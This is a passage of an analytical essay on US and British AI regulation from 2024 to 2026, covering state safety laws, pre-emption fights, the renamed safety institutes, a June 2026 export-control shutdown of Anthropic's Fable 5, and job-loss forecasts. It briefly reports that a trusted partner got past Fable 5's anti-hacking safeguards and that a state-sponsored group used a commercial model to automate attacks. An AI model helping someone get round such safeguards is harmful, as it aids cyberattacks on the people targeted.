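In his message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He added that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. Critics who focus on present harms make similar points, but he also noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The message doesn't show how much the lobbying affected him.

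He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with the view, held by OpenAI, that the state had no role in risks to national security.

### What survived in California and New York

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on advanced models, and Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The new law relies mostly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office and protect whistleblowers. The law leaves out SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing dangerous models.

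Legislators weakened SB 53 further in its last weeks. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers could also withhold from the public their risk assessments of models they used only internally, as long as they gave the state summaries. Anthropic supported the bill, as did civil society, labour and AI safety groups. An earlier Assembly analysis lists TechEquity Action among the supporters. TechEquity Action belongs to Catherine Bracy's organisation, which works mostly on the technology industry's effects on housing and labour.

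New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, got a stricter version through the legislature in June 2025. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the bill down until it resembled California's law, and signed it in December.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
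|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | As in SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
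| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

States would probably not have passed these laws without people who worried about catastrophe. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one, including a 2023 report from California. They recorded every risk the committees mentioned, however briefly. Eleven reports mentioned discrimination or toxic content, about three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and none mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. If states had relied on their committees, they would have regulated something else, or perhaps nothing, since Vermont's committee recommended no new AI regulation.

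### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

The opposition's China argument soon became national policy. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), who teaches law in China, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". The term refers to the belief that each month gained in AI development does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so governments should win the race before regulating.

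His evidence is mostly speeches and company documents. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American leadership. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces.

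That spring the White House asked companies what should go into its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", argued that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked Washington to override state laws on the most advanced models. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, which linked every proposal to China, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. The White House published the plan in July 2025. It opened with a declaration that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI, called for fewer regulatory barriers, and discouraged state regulation of AI.

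These documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted and how they argued for it. They are weaker evidence of whether the argument changed anyone's mind, since Cruz and Trump had favoured deregulation for years. Abiri puts Anthropic in the same group, though it fits less well. In its submission, Anthropic wanted to maintain American dominance and remove barriers to using AI, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model quickly. It supported SB 53 the same year, so a company can believe in the race and still accept some regulation.

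Abiri thinks the Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true, and he disputes each of them.

1. *A lead will last.* He finds that it doesn't. In one ranking, which compares models by users' preferences, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.
2. *Regulation slows companies down enough to matter.* He replies that China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and that regulators there held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision got to market faster and raised more money.
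3. *Getting there first makes a country safer.* He argues that removing safeguards makes cyberattacks easier in the near term, spreads the ability to make biological weapons after that, and eventually leads governments to deploy systems that nobody can control.

The first argument has held up fairly well, because late in 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind, though it won't persuade someone who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive. The second is weaker than it looks. Much of the evidence comes from finance, medicines and car emissions, and a survey that Abiri offers as evidence about AI asked investors about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. In the third, Abiri uses catastrophic scenarios to argue for more regulation, as the campaigners behind SB 1047 did.

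### Attempts to override the states

Under the US constitution, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's large budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Few people had noticed the provision, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a far-right congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that she would have voted against the bill if she had known it was there.

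Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that left-wing Democrats and union leaders opposed the moratorium, as did Steve Bannon, Senator Josh Hawley and 17 Republican governors. Cruz offered Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a compromise of a five-year moratorium with some exemptions, but it fell apart after Bannon and others contacted her office. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then moved to strike the provision, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

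The vote makes the opposition look more unanimous than it was. A lobbyist told Woolf in an interview that senators had realised by then that the moratorium would fail, so supporting it had become pointless. Conservatives also had many reasons to oppose it that had little to do with extinction. The governors objected to losing powers to protect their citizens. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped to pass a law protecting children from AI. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, considers it blasphemous to try to build a mind greater than the human one. His concern is closer to a catastrophic scenario, though he objects partly to the attempt itself. These conservatives did ally with safety campaigners against the companies and federal interference, but the allies would probably disagree about what to put in a law.

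In December 2025, after Congress declined to add pre-emption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. But a president can't repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework that would override many state AI laws.

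Some people sympathetic to AI safety wanted a deal. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that safety advocates should accept federal pre-emption in exchange for federal rules on the most advanced models. He feared that if they defeated Trump's technology advisers, populists with a poor grasp of AI would take over. He also thought the Action Plan had delivered on some safety questions. Under such a deal, states could lose their laws before Congress had written a good one.

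### Campaign money and the midterms

In August 2025, the month after the Senate vote, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group raised more than $100 million, and Meta created its own super PACs for state races.

One of Leading the Future's first targets was Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. The super PAC's leaders say in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* that laws like his "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". They did not discuss whether advanced models could help someone build a weapon, the danger the Act addresses. On the other side, two former congressmen, a Republican and a Democrat, founded Public First to support candidates who favoured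 AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its political arm.

Leicht had predicted that the industry's money would achieve less than it expected. The industry was copying Fairshake, a super PAC that had frightened politicians into supporting cryptocurrency. Fairshake succeeded because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians lost nothing by giving in. But voters do care about AI's effects on jobs, children and electricity bills, and a candidate can gain support by being attacked by technology billionaires. Leicht also explained why Trump's advisers attacked safety advocates more than they attacked the populists, who disliked technology more. There were no effective altruists among Republican politicians, so attacking them offended nobody in the party.

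The midterm elections of November 2026 largely bore him out. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concluded that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. Most of these are present harms, so the result shows that opposing the industry did not hurt candidates much, but not that voters had come to fear a takeover by AI. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will probably be less willing to override state laws without replacing them.

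### Which fears the deregulators use

Catastrophe warnings could give cover to deregulation only if deregulators used them, and in this case most rejected them. Arnold and Toner quote a technology executive who wanted no regulation until there was meaningful harm, "not imaginary scenarios". The deregulators mostly feared a Chinese victory rather than an AI takeover. Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, invoked competition with China while denying that AGI was near.

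For some people, such as Aschenbrenner, the race narrative depends on the same inflated idea of AI's power as the extinction warnings. But companies used competition with China to argue against regulation before many politicians worried about extinction. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. This argument did not depend on a belief in superintelligence.

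Some exceptions remain. OpenAI's 2024 letter argued that states should stay out because the weapons risks were so serious, and Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI posed grave threats to national security but that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Abiri thinks Amodei's framing encourages acceleration more than regulation. It may well have done so, but Amodei was also asking for regulation, and his company later supported the only kind of state law that had a realistic chance of passing.

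### Everyday harms and the largest firms

Newsom's objection to size thresholds is the best argument against laws like SB 1047. A small program that wrongly rejects tenants or job applicants may harm thousands of people, and a law triggered by 10²⁶ operations does not cover it. The objection would matter most if states had been choosing between the two kinds of law, but they mostly passed laws on everyday harms anyway. Migineishvili and colleagues cite figures showing that states had enacted more than 131 laws on AI by 2024, and very few of them concerned catastrophe. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the legislature, and Inside Global Tech expected the two to become national standards together. Colorado later postponed its law under pressure from businesses, much as the EU delayed its high-risk duties. Opponents did not need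 warnings of extinction to get either delay.

The committee reports also contain much of what critics blame on catastrophe warnings. They usually treated AI as unavoidable, and New Jersey's committee warned against waiting until people understood the technology better. Of the 35 outside participants who informed that committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. If company experts can dominate discussions in which nobody mentions extinction, catastrophe warnings can't be the main reason for their influence.

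Whether the thresholds favor the largest firms depends on what the duties are. Under SB 1047, a start-up could have spent up to $10 million adapting another company's model without taking on any duties, but the original developer would have stayed responsible for harm it could reasonably prevent. A company that gave its models away might therefore have stopped, leaving start-ups to pay OpenAI or Google for access. Opponents reasonably worried that the bill would favor the largest firms. Those firms also opposed it, but a firm can prefer no rule and still lose less from one than its smaller rivals do.

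SB 53 has a different weakness. Wiener said in a California State Senate press release that it would put companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and create a level playing field. This protects careful companies from careless competitors, but it also means the leading laboratories largely wrote the standard themselves. Critics who expect regulatory capture could fairly call this a mild case. The cost to newcomers is low, because the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The leading laboratories gained mainly by keeping out the audits and the release ban that campaigners had wanted in 2024.

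## From AI safety to national security, 2025 to 2026

While the Trump administration was campaigning against state AI safety laws, it and the British government were turning their AI safety bodies into security bodies. Security officials can usually act faster and more secretly than ordinary regulators. The American government acted this way in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

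### Two institutes, renamed

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities, weak security, loss of control and effects on society. On 11 February 2025, US Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Three days later the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

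The government announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It also kept testing advanced models and working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on preventing misalignment.

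The American institute changed more. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, complaining that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. He did not list loss of control, the scenario that most worries people who fear extinction from AI. He also told CAISI to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to resist foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI kept its voluntary testing agreements. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models to test before release since 2024, and many other leading laboratories later joined them.

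The critics' prediction partly came true. Governments founded these bodies amid warnings of catastrophe and soon gave them a security mission. But the officials who made the change wanted to avoid the word "safety", which they associated with regulation, and the American officials also dropped the most catastrophic scenario.

### The order of 2 June

Federal policy on advanced models stayed voluntary until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic said the model was too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software.

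Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

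In late May, Trump postponed signing an order on advanced AI models after the White House had invited AI executives to attend, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final version allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR.

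Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. Under it, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security jointly develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government early access and to help it choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. This part of the order may not be read as authority for compulsory licensing.

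The order's other measures are mostly defensive. It set up a clearinghouse to find and patch software flaws, and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. Narayanan and Kapoor would call this resilience. The order does not mention extinction or loss of control. A commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* nevertheless considered the order a fairly major win for the administration's safety faction over the accelerationists around David Sacks, but objected that officials were classifying the details.

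### The shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to block hacking. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

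*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published on the legal website Lawfare, sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what went wrong. Sacks, who had by then left the White House, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power. Anthropic answered that the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed Anthropic's view in an open letter.

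On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Lutnick wrote of "significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

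Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the method Amazon found, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

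### A licence in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He made the argument at length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026) and returned to it in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026). No single step created a licence, but the government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it first and, in practice, decides when the public may have it. Companies can decline to take part, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner thinks OpenAI must have taken note of this before agreeing to hold back GPT-5.6.

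Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June episode the worst version of licensing because companies had no stated test and no right of appeal, which a licensing law would normally give them. Just Security, a law and policy website, says the president could not have imposed compulsory licences without a statute authorising them. The Commerce Department instead used export law, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it. Rozenshtein considers this plausible for the model's weights, but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, presumably because existing law did not clearly cover it. The Harvard Law Review also considers this use of export law strained, and notes that Trump's officials had rescinded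 the Biden rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

The order gave officials until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had no plan to publish it, that companies submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* adds that only participating companies may see it, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Senators wrote to ask for details. In October Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether participating companies could share models with foreign governments, a question that matters to Britain's institute. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing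 to release anything about the framework.

### Why it happened to Anthropic

Critics of Anthropic thought it had got what it asked for. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, said of its publicity, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand." Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI*, published within days of the shutdown, argues that Anthropic had long lobbied for strict export controls and urged Washington to treat trade and industrial policy as matters of national security. On this view, the two sides agreed, despite their quarrel, that AI is a tool of competition between great powers.

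Anthropic's warnings about Mythos made it harder to argue afterwards that the government was exaggerating, but Anthropic had asked for a different policy. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed that the government be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The government used that power without the assessors or the protection. The directive also contradicted Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, because it cut off British users just as it did Chinese ones. Dean Ball, a former Trump official, found this absurd in an administration that was willing to sell advanced chips to China.

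Others saw the directive as punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated it as proof that his department had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. OpenAI's experience two weeks later suggests that the administration was worried about more than one company, but the two were treated unequally. OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received a ban three days after its release. On the other hand, the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic throughout and settled the matter in under three weeks, while the Pentagon's case continued.

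The remaining explanation is that the government faced a dangerous capability and had no better tool. The best evidence for this is what Mythos can do. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the April model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was less clear that it was much better at finding them. An unnamed White House official called the export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic. This explanation fits the order of 2 June well, but it fits the directive less well if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic and the cybersecurity leaders said. The government has published nothing to show otherwise.

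The capability probably explains why the administration wanted early access to models, and its hostility to Anthropic probably explains some of the severity of the 12 June decision, though outsiders can't prove the motive. The decision served neither the neoliberal nor the neoconservative agenda very well. It was a heavy intervention in a private market, and RANE, a risk intelligence firm, thought such restrictions could hand Chinese developers a victory. According to Lawfare, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released an open model the day after the shutdown and advertised that no border could cut off its users. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, soon promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

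### Securitisation, step by step

In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's account, securitisation involves a speaker, a threat, an audience that accepts it and an exceptional measure. One of the two government decisions of June 2026 fits this account better than the other.

| Element | Order of 2 June | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Trump, after Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos | Lutnick, with Sacks defending him in public |
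| Threat | Hacking with advanced AI | Adversaries getting past Fable 5's safeguards |
| What needed protection | Government systems and critical infrastructure | National security, without details |
| Audience | AI companies, some of which bargained over the terms | Anthropic, which had to comply at once |
| Measure | Early access, triggered by a classified test | A ban on use by all foreigners |

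The order is a mild case. Companies objected to 90 days and got 30, which is ordinary lobbying, although the secret threshold is unusual for regulation. The directive was exceptional because it withdrew a product already on sale and, according to both Rozenshtein and Lawfare, was the first use of export controls on an AI model.

The directive's audience is a problem for the theory. Lutnick persuaded hardly anybody beforehand, and many of the people best able to judge the threat rejected his claim when they heard it. Buzan and colleagues account for such cases by arguing that securitisation can become institutionalised. Where a threat is persistent, as in military affairs, governments build agencies and laws that already assume urgency, so officials no longer have to argue for it each time. Export control works this way. Congress exempted it from the usual public consultation in 2018, so the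 Commerce Department could send Anthropic a letter with immediate effect. The measure relied on acceptance that legislators had given eight years earlier, with other technologies in mind.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, applies the theory to the same events and presents the order as more worrying than the ban. It argues that officials are moving the question of who may use a model out of open politics and into a narrow circle. Some of its evidence is weaker, because laboratories have staged releases on grounds of danger since OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. It is strongest on consequences, such as how focusing on the most advanced closed models draws attention from basic defences like proper login controls. Controls on the newest models would not have stopped the Chinese state-sponsored group that, by Anthropic's account, used a commercially available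 model and custom software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025.

RUSI also fears capture in the opposite direction, with the government shaping the companies, because each laboratory negotiates alone and a "trusted partner" of the state gains a commercial advantage it won't want to lose.

Extinction warnings played little part in any of this. The threat was hacking, which security agencies had worked on for decades, and the order would probably have followed Mythos even if nobody had ever signed a statement about human extinction. The order might have come later without Anthropic's alarm in April, because companies rarely announce that a product is too dangerous to sell.

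### One word, three governments

Securitisation theory focuses more on how an issue becomes a matter of security than on what officials do afterwards. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to trace that later stage in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

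They turned each set of texts into a network of words. A window of 15 words moved along the text, and two words had a link if they turned up together in the window often enough. The measure of "enough" was normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The result is 0 when the two words appear together no more often than chance predicts, and 1 when they appear only together. Guo and Zhang kept some links between very common words that this measure would have removed. They then calculated which words had the most links and which were linked to other well-connected words. They took the second group as a sign of how each government carries out its policy.

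| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with the most links | "high risk" | "risk" | *anquan* (both "safety" and "security") |
| Words at the core of the network | Conformity assessment, notified bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Closest neighbours of "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |

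Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same word for different things. The EU certifies products, the United States manages the reliability of systems in each sector, and China keeps information services from disturbing social order. Each government has interpreted the threat in terms of the work its institutions already did.

The European result is the most solid. The American one is fragile because it may rest on very few words. A single appearance of a word falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" occurs in exactly 15 American windows, 14 of them shared with "safety", so it apparently appeared only once. "Reliability" has the same count, so the claim that Washington treats safety as an engineering property may rest on a sentence or two. Guo and Zhang caution that texts show policy as written, not as enforced.

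Their general idea still explains the events of June 2026 well. The United States had an export law but no law on advanced models, so the government treated a flaw in a chatbot's safeguards as an export problem. But their description of the American approach, in which industry largely regulates itself, no longer fit by the end of the month. The EU had a published statute that gave its AI Office the power to demand information and evaluate general-purpose models itself.

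### Who decides how safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute make a more serious accusation, that talk of existential risk and an arms race lowers safety standards for military AI.

They start from the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who helped found the study of technological risk during the Cold War. Starr distinguished measuring a risk, which engineers can do, from deciding how much of it to accept, which in a democracy belongs to the public and its representatives. He thought it a mark of autocracy when experts took over that decision. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers could then test a plant against a limit they had not chosen themselves.

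No society has agreed on a numerical limit for AI risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that laboratories and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with limits of their own, justified by the need to beat China and by speculative catastrophes. They call this "safety revisionism", because it keeps the vocabulary of safety engineering but changes its meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting, measured against a limit fixed beforehand. They say Google DeepMind's framework uses the safety case to set the limit itself. "Red-teaming", which once meant a realistic attack on an organisation's defences, now often means prompting a chatbot until it produces something harmful.

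The harm comes when armed forces buy AI on this basis. A general model may do well on broad tests that barely measure its ability to choose targets. Aviation authorities, by comparison, do not certify "generic" vehicles. Their examples include Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where the armed forces relied on faulty machine translation of intercepted Arabic and used mobile phone signals, which miss children without phones, to estimate how many civilians were in an area. They fear that low military standards will spread to policing, energy and border control.

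The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure any standard before and after the race narrative took hold. The Gaza cases show armed forces using unreliable systems, but not that fear of extinction led them to do so. Many people who fear extinction want AI development halted. In 2026, contrary to what the paper would lead one to expect, Anthropic set limits on military use and the Pentagon demanded their removal. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly reply that a company should not decide those limits either. Their dismissal of general capability tests also looks worse now that models nobody built as weapons have broken into real companies' systems.

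The question of who sets the limit also applies to the 2026 order. The government's threshold is based on how well a model can hack and does not set how much risk the public should bear. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot argue that it is too high or too low.

### More oversight, less accountability

The government knows more about AI models than it did at the start of 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. Officials with expertise in hacking test models before release, the largest American developers take part, and Anthropic has agreed to report malicious use. Conner, who distrusts the administration, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. People worried about catastrophe had asked for early testing for years, and the Trump administration provided it after promising the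 opposite.

The tests bring only a narrow benefit. They concern hacking, so a model could pass them and still discriminate against people or deceive its users. The tests no longer apply to open models once those are public, and Chinese developers have no reason to cooperate.

The public lost more. The Atlantic Council notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security usually explains its restrictions in the Federal Register but negotiated Anthropic's terms privately, so the next company has no guidance. Conner imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nothing known about the framework would prevent this or reveal it.

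Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. That doesn't justify hiding who may refuse a release, how long a review can last or how a company can appeal. The EU publishes its AI Office's powers and allows independent experts to carry out evaluations. However, RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice doesn't define the "appropriate access" that outside testers should have, and that laboratories hesitate to open up to a regulator. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited release in the summer of 2026, and people outside the process still can't judge whether the delay made anyone safer.

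## Planning for mass job loss

Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs in 2026, but one of the most alarming forecasts had come from the left a year earlier. In *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee warned that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. Sanders hoped the forecast would win workers more protection. Critics reply that forecasts like this help employers, because people who expect a machine to replace them ask for less.

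### Where the 97 million came from

Sanders's staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a government database. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, how far AI or other machines could do each task within ten years: not at all, with a person involved, partly or fully. They combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones, and converted it into the percentage of workers who would be displaced. Then they multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results. By this method, machines would replace 89 per cent of fast food and counter workers, 64 per cent of accountants and 40 per cent of registered nurses.

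The weak step is converting automatable tasks into lost jobs. Suppose 90,000 people do a job with one core task that machines could fully take over and one supplementary task that they couldn't. If core tasks count double, the job scores two-thirds, and if that score converts directly into job losses, 60,000 people are out of work. That would be right only if the remaining task takes up a third of everyone's time, employers find the machines worth buying, and lower prices don't bring in more customers.

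Scherer objects that the main source for the figure was ChatGPT, which he thinks nobody should use to make policy. The staff acknowledged the figure's limits as fully as he could reasonably ask, writing that nobody knows what will happen, that their analysis has all of ChatGPT's limitations, and that it describes one possible future in which companies push automation aggressively. Those caveats make the figure a scenario, but the report's subtitle, which says AI could destroy nearly 100 million jobs in a decade, turned it into a campaign message.

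The method is a bigger problem than the chatbot, and other forecasts use it too. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviewed 28 of the studies that journalists cite most. Thirteen found that AI is causing or will cause significant job losses, and more than half of those used an AI model to judge which tasks AI could do. Another 13 found the effect unclear, and two expected new jobs to make up for the losses. TechEquity, Catherine Bracy's organisation, campaigns for rules on AI at work, so it has little reason to downplay the danger.

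Forecasters who also consider costs and adoption give much lower estimates. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9 per cent of American workers, or 15 million people, over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). Many of them would find other work. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects net losses of less than 2 to 4 per cent over five years.

### What employers do with the forecast

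The research firm Forrester uses "AI-washing" to describe companies that blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons, or that lay people off before AI has delivered the savings they expect (Fortune, 2026). Oxford Economics thinks companies do this mainly to please investors, who would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman agrees that some companies do this, though he says AI has also displaced some workers.

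AI-washing weakens part of the evidence in Sanders's report. His staff cited companies' enthusiasm for AI alongside their layoffs, including 27,000 at Amazon since 2022. But Fortune judged that Amazon made its cuts in early 2026 to trim a bloated corporate staff. Critics of big companies may therefore have mistaken statements meant to appeal to investors for admissions that AI was replacing workers.

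Managers can also benefit from the threat of replacing workers without carrying it out. In Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), Merchant describes managers using AI to speed up work and to discourage staff from organising or asking for a raise. Translators now often check machine output, which lets employers say the job needs less skill and pay less for it. Scherer adds that some companies quietly rehired dismissed staff or gave their work to gig workers.

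Merchant has heard from hundreds of workers, but they chose to contact him, so their accounts show that these things happen but not how often. The fear that such threats depend on is common. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) describes an OECD survey in which 16 per cent of workers were extremely or very worried about losing their job to AI within a year, and another 40 per cent had some concern. It is much harder to say how far this fear has lowered their wages.

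### How many layoffs AI has caused

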